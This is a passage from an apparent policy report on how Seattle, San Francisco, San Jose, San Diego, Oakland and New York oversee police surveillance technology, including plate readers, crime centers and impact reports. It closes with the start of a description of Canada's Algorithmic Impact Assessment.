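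A material update, such as a change in the purpose or manner of use, needs another council vote. Departments can make smaller updates themselves if they mark them in the report. Routine patches need no new report, but upgrades that materially change what a tool can do require an updated one. Under the ordinance, a department may install a security patch that happens to add surveillance capabilities, but it must not use them before the council approves, unless the city's chief technology officer finds that the department can't avoid using them.

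Much therefore depends on the word "material", which city staff normally interpret. They decide whether a product is surveillance technology and whether an existing impact report covers it. The council receives a list of these decisions every quarter and can designate a product as surveillance technology if it disagrees.

### Twenty-eight technologies, then twelve

Seattle started with 28 technologies it already owned. It did not finish taking their impact reports through the council until 2024, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). One report takes six or seven months to prepare, according to Government Technology.

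In September 2024, Seattle removed 16 technologies from the list, leaving 12. It explained that some were no longer in use and that staff had regrouped others under a more current reading of the criteria. Regrouping tools still in use matters more than dropping unused ones, because the list helps determine what officials examine each year. The City of Seattle's *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* covered several technologies, including the fire department's dispatch system. The next review, Bland and Thakorlal's *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2025), covered only the transport department's traffic cameras. The shorter list is a likely reason for the narrower coverage, though the City Auditor's office, which wrote both reviews, does not cover police tools in them.

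In Seattle, new products seldom lead to a new impact report. The city's figures for three recent quarters come from Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), *2025 Third Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) and *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Requests for privacy review | New impact report required | Covered by an existing report | Exempt |
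|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 57 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| July–September 2025 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April–June 2026 | 105 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Most of the 229 requests did not involve surveillance. The one new impact report was for fire department drones. In the last row, the 11 items that an existing report covered all came from the police, and staff ruled that none was a material change.

Seven of those 11 relied on the same impact report, which covered tools that extract data from phones and computers. They included a program for breaking encryption, another for scanning a computer quickly without copying all of it, and several forensic laptops. Each decision seems reasonable alone. A replacement laptop gives the police no new power, and under the entries for the phone tools, officers need a warrant or written consent. But the procedure did not require anyone to ask how many more devices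 the police could open with all seven. These purchases follow the same pattern as the invented example, but nobody can say whether their combined risk would have passed a sensible threshold.

Staff also can't classify a tool that nobody submits. In 2020, emails showed that a Seattle officer had tried unapproved facial recognition software on his phone and planned to use the experience to argue for buying it. Lisa Judge, the city's inspector general for public safety, warned the police chief in *Systemic Risks to Compliance with Chapter 14.18 of Seattle Municipal Code* (2020) that officers might not understand the ordinance. She had found no specific instructions about it in the police manual, three years after it passed.

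### Plate readers, cameras and a crime center

Under the ordinance, the biggest changes did go before the council. By September 2025, the council had voted on five material updates, covering heat-sensing video from helicopters, tracking devices, plate readers, street cameras and the real-time crime center.

Before the plate reader update in June 2024, 11 police vehicles had the system, according to The Urbanist, a local news site. The update let the police expand it to 360 vehicles, and they finished the work that October. The system reads plates through high-definition video cameras in patrol cars. Although the ordinance exempts cameras on police vehicles, the city submitted the plate-reading function for a vote. A rule that covered only hardware could have missed that function.

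Mayor Bruce Harrell's next proposal combined street cameras, crime center software and microphones to detect gunshots. The 2024 budget set aside $1.5 million for the cameras and microphones but barred the police from spending it without another ordinance. The microphones were dropped before the final vote. Hacks & Wonks' *Seattle Moves Forward with Surveillance Expansion Despite Lack of Pilot Data* describes them as "ultimately defeated". On October 8, 2024, the council approved the cameras and the software.

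The City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation* approved a pilot of cameras in places with concentrated gun violence, human trafficking and persistent felony crime. It called for evaluations at the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, after which the city would decide whether to continue, change, move or stop the project. It also directed the police to study cameras for more neighbourhoods and for other problems, such as illegal street racing. The council was planning for possible growth before the pilot began, which Lindblom would have found sensible if the evaluation came first.

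Seattle's crime center opened on May 20, 2025. Three weeks after the program started, the police wanted to stop calling it a pilot, the journalist Amy Sundberg reported in *SPD wants to stop calling its surveillance program a "pilot"*. On September 9, before the first evaluation was due, the council voted 7–2 to put cameras in three more areas and connect the transport department's traffic cameras to the crime center. Hacks & Wonks put the addition at more than 365 cameras. *Seattle Council Greenlights Police Surveillance Expansion, Ignoring Community Objections* (Sundberg, 2025) reports that more than 100 people came to speak against it.

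The expansion counted as a material update, so it triggered a review under Seattle's ordinance, but that review was less thorough than the first. For a new technology, a working group of stakeholders assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties. The ordinance does not require a new assessment for an update, so the city only notified the group. The Community Police Commission and the city's Office for Civil Rights objected in letters that reached the police chief on the Friday before the Tuesday vote. The chief's reply, Barnes's *RTCC Expansion* (2025), is dated the day of the vote, although the city's equity report dates it two days earlier. Council members therefore had little time to weigh the objections or the reply.

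Seattle ran into the problem with resetting the count when its council compared the expansion with a system it had approved 11 months earlier. Nothing in the process required anyone to assess the plate readers, street cameras, traffic cameras and software together, even though the police would be using them together. Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) describes all of these feeding into the crime center, along with 911 calls and officers' locations.

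### The pause and the city's own audits

Katie Wilson, who succeeded Harrell as mayor, had campaigned against surveillance. In March 2026 she postponed the new cameras on Capitol Hill and in the Central District. She allowed the police to install the third group, near the stadiums, but turned them on only for the World Cup that summer. She also commissioned an audit from the Policing Project at New York University School of Law for about $500,000, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

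Seattle turned off all its plate readers the same month because they did not comply with a new state law on collecting, keeping and sharing plate data. The city had used its own process to approve an expansion to 360 vehicles.

At the end of September, the Office of Inspector General and the City Auditor each published a review. The inspector general's figures, reported in KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026), show that the network had spread beyond police equipment. The crime center could receive live video from 427 cameras, of which 308 belonged to the police, 96 to the transport department and 23 to private owners. Private owners had registered another 893 cameras, so analysts could see where those cameras were and ask for footage.

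Many of the problems arose where one system connected to another. Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, reported that the crime center had been streaming traffic cameras without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data. In an earlier audit, *Surveillance Usage Review*, Sumitani (2021) found that the transport department had no written agreements with other city users of its cameras. Five years later, Sundberg reported that critical agreements were still missing.

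The inspector general concluded that police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider" private cameras when they developed and approved the two impact reports, one on street cameras and one on the crime center. *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an article on the activist news site Through the Static that quotes the review at length, gives March 15, 2027, as the deadline for rules on where the police may use private cameras. By then, the first private feeds will have been live for months without such rules.

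The review's findings on actual use were partly reassuring. Analysts saved 1,659 clips as evidence in 2025, and 98 percent related to high-priority calls or serious or violent crime. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had improperly shared the data. But those figures cover only saved clips, and analysts could watch a camera without giving a reason. City policy prohibited proactive surveillance, but the software could not prevent or monitor it. The inspector general asked the police to require a case number or other justification by October 16.

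These reviews are an achievement of Seattle's ordinance, which requires the inspector general to examine the tools' use, data sharing and effects on civil liberties. But they came a year after the expansion, and the council had voted without them.

### The Policing Project's audit and the mayor's decision

The Policing Project released its audit on November 9, 2026. The group's independence had come into question in March, when Barnett (2026) reported in *What Is the NYU Policing Project* that Seattle's police chief sat on its advisory board. The chief resigned from the board that week. The group also favours regulating police technology over banning it, so it was more likely to propose conditions than a shutdown.

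The 77-page audit made 19 recommendations and took no position on whether to expand or even keep the crime center, KIRO 7 reported in *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center* (2026). The auditors called for stronger auditing and an end to the indefinite storage of some footage. They also called for fixes to AI searches that left no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026).

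Katie Kinsey, the Policing Project's chief of staff, described connected cameras with analysts and AI as "really a different kind of technology". *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of software that lets analysts search footage by object type and clothing colour. The search is not very reliable, and it returned a pigeon when the police tested it by looking for a person in a gray shirt and gray pants.

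The most contested recommendation followed from treating the cameras as one system. The police would need a judge's approval to reconstruct a person's movements from many cameras' past footage, which the auditors considered a search in the legal sense even though each camera recorded only a public place. The police would not need a warrant to look at a single camera at a crime scene or to follow someone during an emergency.

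Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead. According to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026), she adopted some of the recommendations and said the city would spend the next several months working through them, including rules on retention and access. Kinsey had said the center should continue only with the additional policies. Seattle approved the expansion before writing those policies and before the pilot's second evaluation was due.

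Wilson did not adopt the warrant requirement. When asked why, she said the police don't use the center to track people after the fact, and a police spokesman agreed (Barnett 2026, *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help*). But Barnett's account of the audit describes analysts going back through footage to follow suspects. If the spokesman is right, the case for the rule is stronger. He said that following someone from camera to camera would be cumbersome with current technology. Better software could remove that obstacle. A warrant requirement would hardly disrupt police work now but would disrupt it much more once detectives relied on such tracking, as Collingridge's argument predicts.

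The mayor justified proceeding by citing the shortage of officers, the families of crime victims and her conversations with staff who found the cameras useful. The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) examined 220,000 responses to 911 calls and reported that officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when crime center analysts helped. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because analysts are more likely to join serious cases or ones where a camera might help. The Policing Project called the evidence that such surveillance solves or prevents crime "thin". It noted that the center supported 17 homicide investigations in 2025, of which the police closed 10. But the police counted any action by an analyst as support, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful.

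Wilson also relied on a safeguard against federal demands for footage. The Seattle City Council's *Setting the record straight on misconceptions about technology* (2026) explains that the ordinance "requests" a 60-day camera shutdown if the federal government subpoenas footage from the vendor. Wilson promised such a shutdown if the city received a demand it could not legally refuse. The audit warned, however, that outsiders could also obtain footage through an ordinary public records request. Such a request can be anonymous, and it would not trigger a shutdown tied to subpoenas.

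The pause kept cameras out of two neighbourhoods for about eight months and produced a public list of gaps and some commitments to fix them. But the mayor had chosen to pause and could end the pause without another council vote, because the council had already approved the whole expansion in 2025.

### Proposals for cumulative review

In March 2026, the Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, a civilian oversight body, wrote a letter in favour of cumulative review. Other fields of law have already tried the idea. The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement lets a public body make small changes to a contract without inviting new bids if the changes, added together, stay under 10 percent of the original value for goods and services. Another provision of the directive, for extra work that becomes necessary later, allows increases of up to 50 percent and applies the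 limit to each change separately, but bans using successive changes to get around the rules.

Risk is harder to add up than money, but American environmental law shows how a government can handle effects that can't be reduced to a single score. Regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project together with other past, present and foreseeable actions, because minor actions could have significant combined effects. They also barred agencies from avoiding review by dividing a project into small parts. The White House council that issued the regulations withdrew them in 2025, after decades of complaints that environmental reviews took too long. Cumulative surveillance reviews could draw the same complaint. If the police in the invented example made their 12 changes in one year, a new review would begin every three months, but a Seattle impact report takes six or seven months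 to prepare.

A city could limit the work by counting easily counted things, such as live cameras, outside agencies with access and days of storage. If Seattle had required a full review whenever the number of live cameras had grown by a quarter since the last one, the addition of 119 traffic and private cameras to the police's 308 would have required the working group to assess the network again. But a camera count would miss a new AI search, which adds no cameras. Axon, which supplies the crime center's software, has committed to leaving new surveillance features off by default, so the city could review a feature when someone turns it on, provided that person has to report it. Caputo's proposed trigger for material changes to an AI model would also help with software, although it would miss a series of minor updates unless agencies added them together.

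The easiest reform would be to attach a history to every material update, listing each change since the council first approved the tool and the other systems now connected to it. Council members would then see the cumulative change as well as the latest one, without needing a risk score or a long delay. Seattle's technology department has made a related recommendation that departments study the effects of surveillance tools over several years. It also reported that departments were struggling to collect the data they were already required to provide.

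Someone other than the police should keep the running total, because an agency that scores its own changes has a reason to score them low. In Seattle, the inspector general already examines police tools every year and found the private cameras that the impact reports had neglected. Under a cumulative rule, a finding like that could require the working group and the council to review the whole network again before the next expansion.

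## What surveillance ordinances have achieved

Seattle's ordinance is one of many based on Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a sample bill the ACLU published in 2016. The bill would give city councils control over what surveillance technology the police buy and use. By the end of 2020, 15 local governments had such rules, ten of them in California and Massachusetts, according to DeGroff and Fox Cahn's *New CCOPS on the Beat* (2021). San Diego has since adopted similar rules.

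A surveillance ordinance can make the police disclose a tool, change the terms on which they use it, lead elected officials to reject it, or get officers to follow the rules once they have approval. A city may achieve one of these effects without the others.

### The model ordinance, step by step

San Diego's Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance is a fairly complete version of the model. The city's Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, explains it to city departments in *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026).

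| Step | What San Diego requires |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Departments list the surveillance technology they already have |
| Impact report | The department describes the tool, its risks and how it will protect the data |
| Public comment | The department holds a community meeting in each council district where it will use the tool |
| Use policy | The department writes rules on what staff may and may not do with the tool, and the advisory board has 90 days to respond |
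| Council vote | The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights are safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less |
| Annual report | The department reports on use, data sharing and changes, and the council decides whether to continue |
| Enforcement | A department must stop using an existing tool if the council has not approved it within four meetings of first considering it |

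Two of San Diego's rules address gradual change. A department needs the council's approval to use a tool for a purpose or in a place that its use policy does not describe. The annual report must also list every software update, hardware upgrade and change of settings that expanded or reduced what the tool can do, including changes the vendor made on its own. The guide tells departments that don't know about such changes to ask the vendor. The annual report informs the council of some changes that purchase-based triggers miss, but only after they happen. If a vendor adds a feature in March, the council may not read about it until the following February.

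Cities differ most on who votes and who may sue. Of the 15 local governments on DeGroff and Fox Cahn's list, all but New York required a council or similar body to approve a technology. Even where a council votes, a simple majority may not be enough to block one. In Los Angeles, members voted 9–6 in October 2026 to block a police trial of Axon's license plate readers, but they needed ten votes to send the agreement back to the police commission, as Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*.

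Ten of the 15 ordinances let the public sue over violations, usually only after notifying the government and giving it time to fix the problem. Palo Alto's ruled out such lawsuits. Only four banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors, the kind of agreement that kept Baltimore's police from discussing their phone trackers in court.

At first, the ordinances mostly produced disclosures. In February 2020, Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a 62-page report on more than 40 technologies used across 23 city departments, including 26 technologies used by the police. The report gave council members a basis for questions, and before approving the tools, a committee asked how many gunshots the city's detection system had reported and missed, and how many arrests had followed.

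### San Francisco's missing policies

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required the Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, to check compliance every year. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such a law works in practice.

By August 2024 the city had 53 approved use policies, but 31 technologies that departments were already using in 2019 still had none. The police owned 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. Departments were supposed to propose policies for all their older tools by December 2019, but the Board of Supervisors, the city council, didn't adopt the first one until July 2021.

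The ordinance partly explains the delay, because it lets a department keep using an older tool until the supervisors approve or reject a policy for it. The department therefore loses nothing by being late. The advocacy group Secure Justice notified the city of this violation in June 2023 and began legal action in July 2024. San Diego's four-meeting limit puts more pressure on departments, though the count begins only when the council takes up the tool.

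San Francisco also gave its Committee on Information Technology no extra money to guide departments through the process, and the committee assigned only one full-time employee to the work.

Many of the most sensitive tools were exempt from the process. California law stops cities from interfering with the investigations of a sheriff or district attorney, who are county officers. To claim an exemption, each office had to explain in a letter how compliance would obstruct its work. The district attorney exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, and both exempted face recognition software. As a result, GPS tracking is exempt when the sheriff uses it but not when the police or probation departments do. The auditors suggested keeping sensitive details confidential instead, while still requiring a use policy and regular reports.

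The auditors also reviewed annual reports from 12 departments, each covering one technology. All 12 arrived on time, but some contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the fire department wrote only that it had used the technology "according to policy". A supervisor could not have learned from that report whether the drones were worth their cost. The homelessness department wrote that its security camera had been effective in keeping shelter clients safe, without offering data. The auditors chose the 12 reports for convenience, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all reports are this thin. Since December 2024, departments have had to report only every two years, in one document covering all their tools.

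The ordinance lets departments use unapproved technology in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A department must stop within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60. The police had posted six such reports. Four were on time, one was eight days late and one was 45 days late. The city keeps no central record of emergency uses, so the auditors could count only the ones that departments had made public.

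San Francisco's clearest achievement is disclosure, though even that is incomplete. The audit does not report how many proposals the supervisors refused or rewrote. It tested whether departments completed the paperwork, not whether officers obeyed the policies.

### Proposition E

In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the ordinance for the police by passing Proposition E. The police no longer need an approved policy for body cameras or for drones that follow fleeing vehicles, even if the drones use face recognition. The chief of police alone can authorise new public surveillance cameras. The police may also try any other new technology for a year before proposing a policy, and then keep using it until the supervisors decide on the policy.

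Voters openly chose the measure, which was meant to spare the police paperwork, so it is hardly an example of authority being lost unnoticed. But it delays the supervisors' decision until officers have built the tool into their work, and by then, as Collingridge warned, the tool is harder to give up. The trial could also last much longer than a year, because older tools have waited a long time for a policy.

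### San Jose's tiers

The auditors contrasted San Francisco with San Jose, where the amount of review depends on the risk. San Jose's Digital Privacy Office scores a proposed use on three questions: whether it could punish people or only help them, whether the data identify anyone, and whether people know about it and consent. A low-risk use can go ahead without a written plan. A medium-risk use needs annual reports and a written plan, which the office posts online for comment. A high-risk use also needs public meetings and a review by the city manager and the council.

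San Jose's annual reports are also more useful than San Francisco's. Its 2023 report on gunshot detection classified 64 percent of 270 alerts as real gunshots and 19 percent as false alarms. False alarms fell from about a third of alerts up to early July to 6 percent afterwards. The city could not say how many gunshots the system had missed. San Francisco's equivalent report gave only the number of alerts.

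The tiers can't be credited with all of this. San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI, and San Francisco might have produced better reports with that many staff. Tiers also have a weakness, because the score depends on what the city intends to do with a tool. San Diego's streetlights might have scored low in 2016, when officials were talking about traffic and air quality. A city that uses tiers has to score a tool again when its use changes.

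The Board of Supervisors disagreed with the auditors' recommendation of a risk-based system. It replied that the city had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice" and that it treated all surveillance technologies as having risk "to promote equity and consistency". These two claims seem to conflict. The city administrator accepted the audit's other five recommendations, including one to check whether the program had enough staff.

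San Jose's council later used its own powers to change its existing plate reader program. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to keep the cameras but scale back parts of the program, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). The police chief had proposed the changes.

### San Diego's first years under its ordinance

The dispute over San Diego's streetlights led to a stricter law. One campaigner told Gizmodo that privacy groups studied the ordinances in Seattle and Oakland and then spent months lobbying local leaders. The ordinance that the council passed in 2022 gave departments one year to put every existing surveillance tool through review. StateScoop reported that the mayor's office then counted more than 300 tools that needed review, and that in 2023 the council moved the deadline to September 2026.

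In 2024 San Diego's council added exemptions to its surveillance ordinance. According to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026), 24 technologies in about 11 departments were still waiting for review as of July 2026. The backlog had shrunk a great deal, but presumably partly because some tools were exempted rather than reviewed. The ordinance also has a clause for "exigent circumstances", which the police have used to deploy technology before it was approved.

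The hardest case was the plate readers that the council had allowed in 2023. On November 5, 2025, the advisory board recommended that the city stop using them until the police fixed several problems. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) stated that neither the police nor Flock, the plate reader company, was complying with the ordinance. The board wanted Flock to confirm in writing that nobody had accessed the city's data beyond the access the police had reported. It also found that nobody at the city seemed to be reading Flock's security audits, and that the audit Flock supplied did not cover privacy. Flock's contract was only an addendum to the streetlight company's contract.

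The board was less hostile to the technology than this suggests. At the same meeting, it advised the council to approve a revised police use policy (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026, minutes). It complained mainly that the police had not supplied enough evidence. For example, the annual report stated that plate readers had helped with 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides the city has in a year.

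A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to set the board's recommendation aside. On December 9, 2025, the full council considered 54 police technologies together. It approved 52 unanimously, including robots and vehicle trackers, according to ABC 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies*. The streetlight cameras passed 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3. Times of San Diego reported that this was the council's first vote under the ordinance on whether to keep using these tools.

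The board lost the vote, but the police agreed to accept or consider most of its recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Police Chief Scott Wahl told the council that after months of work with the board, his department had expanded its audits, improved its public reports and tightened its rules on sharing data. The day after the vote, two council leaders asked the police to look for other vendors, as Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025) reported.

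San Diego limits storage of plate data to 30 days, while neighbouring Chula Vista, Oceanside and the county sheriff allow a year and Escondido allows two. The city's ordinance may not explain its shorter limit, because La Mesa and National City also keep data for 30 days and neither was on the 2021 list of places with an ordinance.

### Gaps in San Diego's disclosures

Even under San Diego's detailed reporting rules, the police department's annual report omitted that Flock had accidentally opened the department's license plate data to outside agencies. The police had not yet discovered the mistake, according to a presentation by the San Diego Police Department (2025). Wahl argued that the safeguards had worked, since the department's own audit caught it.

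Accounts differ on how serious it was. In December 2025 Mayor Todd Gloria described searches by police agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a compilation of news reports and official statements, reports nearly 13,000 searches by outside agencies, including the Border Patrol and ICE. The board had good reason to want a statement from Flock as well, because a department's annual report can include only what the department knows.

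The police deliberately kept another purchase from the board, the council and the public. In December 2025, the same month as the council's vote, they signed a contract for Flock Nova, software that combines police data from different sources, which can include plate readers and 911 calls. City officials had decided that the software was exempt because it only analysed data from technologies the council had already approved, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026).

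This reading of the exemption leaves out software that makes separate tools more powerful by combining their data. Seattle at least put its crime center software to a vote.

The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not challenge the decision to exempt Nova, but he asked the city to consult the board in close cases. He said the members, as volunteers, have no way of knowing what the city is buying. Councilmember Henry Foster III thought the police had planned to avoid review. The police said they were not using Nova and had no plans to put plate data into it. Blood said that adding the data would expand an approved tool and therefore need review.

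### The vote that ended San Diego's plate readers

San Diego reviews its approvals every year, so the council had to vote on the plate readers again. Support weakened during 2026. In October the police stopped letting officers choose "other" as the reason for a search, as Hargrove and Balc (2026) reported in *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching*. The same month, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support over fears that the data could help immigration enforcement, and a committee voted to end the program.

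On November 12, Voice of San Diego revealed that internal affairs investigators had searched the plate data for two private cars in 2025, one belonging to an officer and the other to a domestic violence victim. The investigators suspected the officer of having a sexual relationship with her after meeting her on a call. Two more council members who had voted for the readers then turned against them. One was Raul Campillo, who had said in December that San Diego had "one of the strongest use policies" for the technology.

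The council president moved the annual review up from December. On November 16 the council voted unanimously to withdraw its approval of plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw its approval of the streetlight cameras, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The mayor promised not to veto the decision. Dozens of other police technologies remained approved.

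The police maintained that these searches had followed the rules. Their policy allowed officers to use plate data for "official law enforcement purposes", which the department took to include misconduct investigations. It had used the data in six such investigations. If the police are right, officers complied with a policy that the council had not fully understood when it approved it. A purpose that broad can't do much to stop function creep, because it covers almost anything a police department does.

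The ordinance contributed to the outcome by putting a vote on the council's calendar and letting the council reject one tool while keeping the rest. But the annual report is supposed to describe how the police use a tool, and the decisive fact came instead from a journalist, about nine months after the report's February deadline. The council could also have acted without an ordinance by refusing to fund the contract.

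### Oakland's advisory commission

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of the fight over the Domain Awareness Center, and for years it was probably the most demanding body of its kind. At a meeting in February 2020, it questioned a police report on the emergency use of drones because members thought the police had broken the ordinance. It also sent the proposed drone policy to a special committee because of worries about flying drones over large crowds. At other times it rejected reports that lacked detail.

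Oakland's ordinance produced disclosure and then real limits. The drone policy came back to the commission at several meetings before the city council approved it in December 2020. By then, the terms had changed so that police could buy only drones whose capabilities matched the policy and could not spend city money on them. DeGroff and Fox Cahn also counted seven technologies for which Oakland had published both a use policy and an impact report.

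The commission had less influence over Flock. In 2025 it voted 4–2 against the police department's proposed policy for the company's cameras. After a council committee deadlocked 2–2 on the contract, the full council approved it in December. The dispute led to resignations from the commission and a lawsuit against the city.

The commission only advises, so the council was entitled to disagree with it. The defeat still does harm, because Oakland's process relied on volunteers who read long technical documents closely and kept asking questions over many meetings. People will be less willing to do that work if they expect the council to ignore them on the purchases that matter most.

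### New York's disclosure law

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires the police to publish a policy describing the use and effects of each surveillance technology and to take public comments. No elected body has to approve the policy. The police accepted comments on their first drafts until late February 2021, and as of that month had scheduled no public meetings.

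The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), the group behind DeGroff and Fox Cahn's research, campaigns against police surveillance in New York. In its introduction to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, S.T.O.P. calls the POST Act one of the weakest laws of its type and accuses the police of systematically trying to evade it. The city's inspector general for the police, who audits compliance, was milder in a 2022 report, finding that the department had largely published what the act required, but that the policies relied on general, repetitive language and often covered several technologies at once.

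When one policy covers a group of tools, the police can add another tool to the group while publishing little new information. Seattle's police did something similar in 2026, when they relied on a single impact report for seven purchases. The New York council responded to grouped policies in 2025 by amending the act, which now requires the police to write separate policies for distinct technologies and give the inspector general a list of the ones they use.

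These amendments improve disclosure but don't add a vote, and the act gives nobody the power to refuse a surveillance technology. A New Yorker who objects to a police drone can read about it and submit a comment, but the police can then use it anyway. The act may still have indirect effects, because reporters and council members can use the published policies to press for other laws.

### The cost of review and the case for it

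Police and city officials object that the ordinances take too much time, and good evidence supports them. San Diego's police are short of officers, and the city had more than 300 tools to review. The city's advisory board itself called the annual report time-consuming and noted that San Diego has no professional privacy staff, so the work falls to employees who may lack the training for it. San Francisco's ordinance puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone.

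However, the exemptions officials have chosen do not fit this complaint very well. If the problem is wasted effort, a city should exempt the park counter first, but San Francisco kept the full process for it and exempted police drones with face recognition. San Diego exempted software that can join several databases. Both cities reduced the burden for tools the police cared about, which tend to be the ones residents have most reason to ask about.

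Supporters can point to the published policies and to changes like Oakland's limits on drones. DeGroff and Fox Cahn concluded that the laws seemed, at least at first, to have increased transparency and local control. They also warned that some agencies filed vague or standard answers, and that the laws work only if community groups keep using the information. San Diego's experience supports that warning. Hundreds of people came to the 2025 meeting, and the board called the public's contributions "invaluable", but few cities can expect such attendance for every tool. San Diego's council approved 52 other tools that night without a dissenting vote.

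| City | Disclosure | Changed terms | Refusal | Compliance after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 53 policies, with 31 older tools missing | Not counted | Not counted | Auditors checked paperwork, not use |
| San Diego | 54 police policies, but not Flock Nova | More audits, tighter sharing rules | Plate readers and streetlight cameras, in 2026 | Police missed outside searches in their annual report |
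| Oakland | Policies and impact reports | Limits on drones | Commission opposed Flock, council approved it | Commission suspected a breach over drones |
| New York | Policies, often vague | Left to the police | No vote | Inspector general checks the policies |

The last column contains the least evidence. A council can see whether a policy exists, but only someone with access to the system's records and the time to read them can find out whether officers follow it. San Jose has gone furthest in checking this. Its privacy office reported that it had reviewed access logs for the city's gunshot detectors and plate readers to verify that the police followed their plans.

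### What nobody has measured

No study has compared cities that have an ordinance with similar cities that don't, so nobody can say how much of what happened in San Diego or Oakland was due to the law. Places without an ordinance have also turned against plate readers. Mountain View, which was not on the 2021 list, ended its Flock contract months before San Diego did. According to ABC 10News, 20 places around the country voted in 2025 to disable, reject or drop the company's technology.

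A simple comparison of cities with and without surveillance ordinances would be misleading. Cities pass these laws when they already have active privacy groups and sympathetic councils, and those cities might have limited surveillance anyway. An ordinance also reveals problems, so San Diego could appear to misuse its plate readers more than a neighbour that never checks its logs.

The laws may also have effects that leave no record. A police department might not propose a tool because it expects a hostile hearing, and it would then look the same as a department that never wanted the tool. Seattle's first ordinance raised the same problem.

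The police departments' argument has a similar gap. They say that review delays tools that would help them solve crimes, but nobody has measured how many cases have gone unsolved because of a delay. San Diego's police credited plate readers with more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and with a 20 percent fall in vehicle theft from 2023 to 2024. Vehicle theft also fell steeply across the United States that year, so the drop in San Diego does not show what the city would have lost by waiting.

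Researchers could do better with existing records. Cities adopted their ordinances in different years, so a study could compare several cities before and after adoption with similar cities that had not yet passed one. It could measure what the ordinances are supposed to affect, such as how long police keep plate data, how many outside agencies can search it and how often officers give a specific reason for a search. Plate reader logs record searches in both groups of cities, so the study would not have to rely on what each department chose to report.

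## What impact assessments have achieved

Under a surveillance ordinance, elected officials review a tool, but the agency that wants a system usually assesses its impact internally, which means it is judging its own project. Seattle's surveillance impact reports combine the two approaches, because the council votes on them. Impact assessments can cover software that no council would have time to debate, such as a program that sorts benefit claims.

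How well an impact assessment works when delegation is gradual depends on who decides that a system needs one, whether the result can stop the system, whether later changes to the system reopen the assessment, and whether the public can read it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required a standard form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, since 2019. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the form's users. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, that is, one affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data,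 so a Canadian version of Robodebt would have needed an assessment.

The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the most points each group of risk questions can add:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
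| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people's rights, health and finances | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department adds up its risk points. If it also earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points for reducing risk, which takes 62 points, it may deduct 15 percent from the risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the impact level. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties, among others, to each level:

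| Level | Score | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

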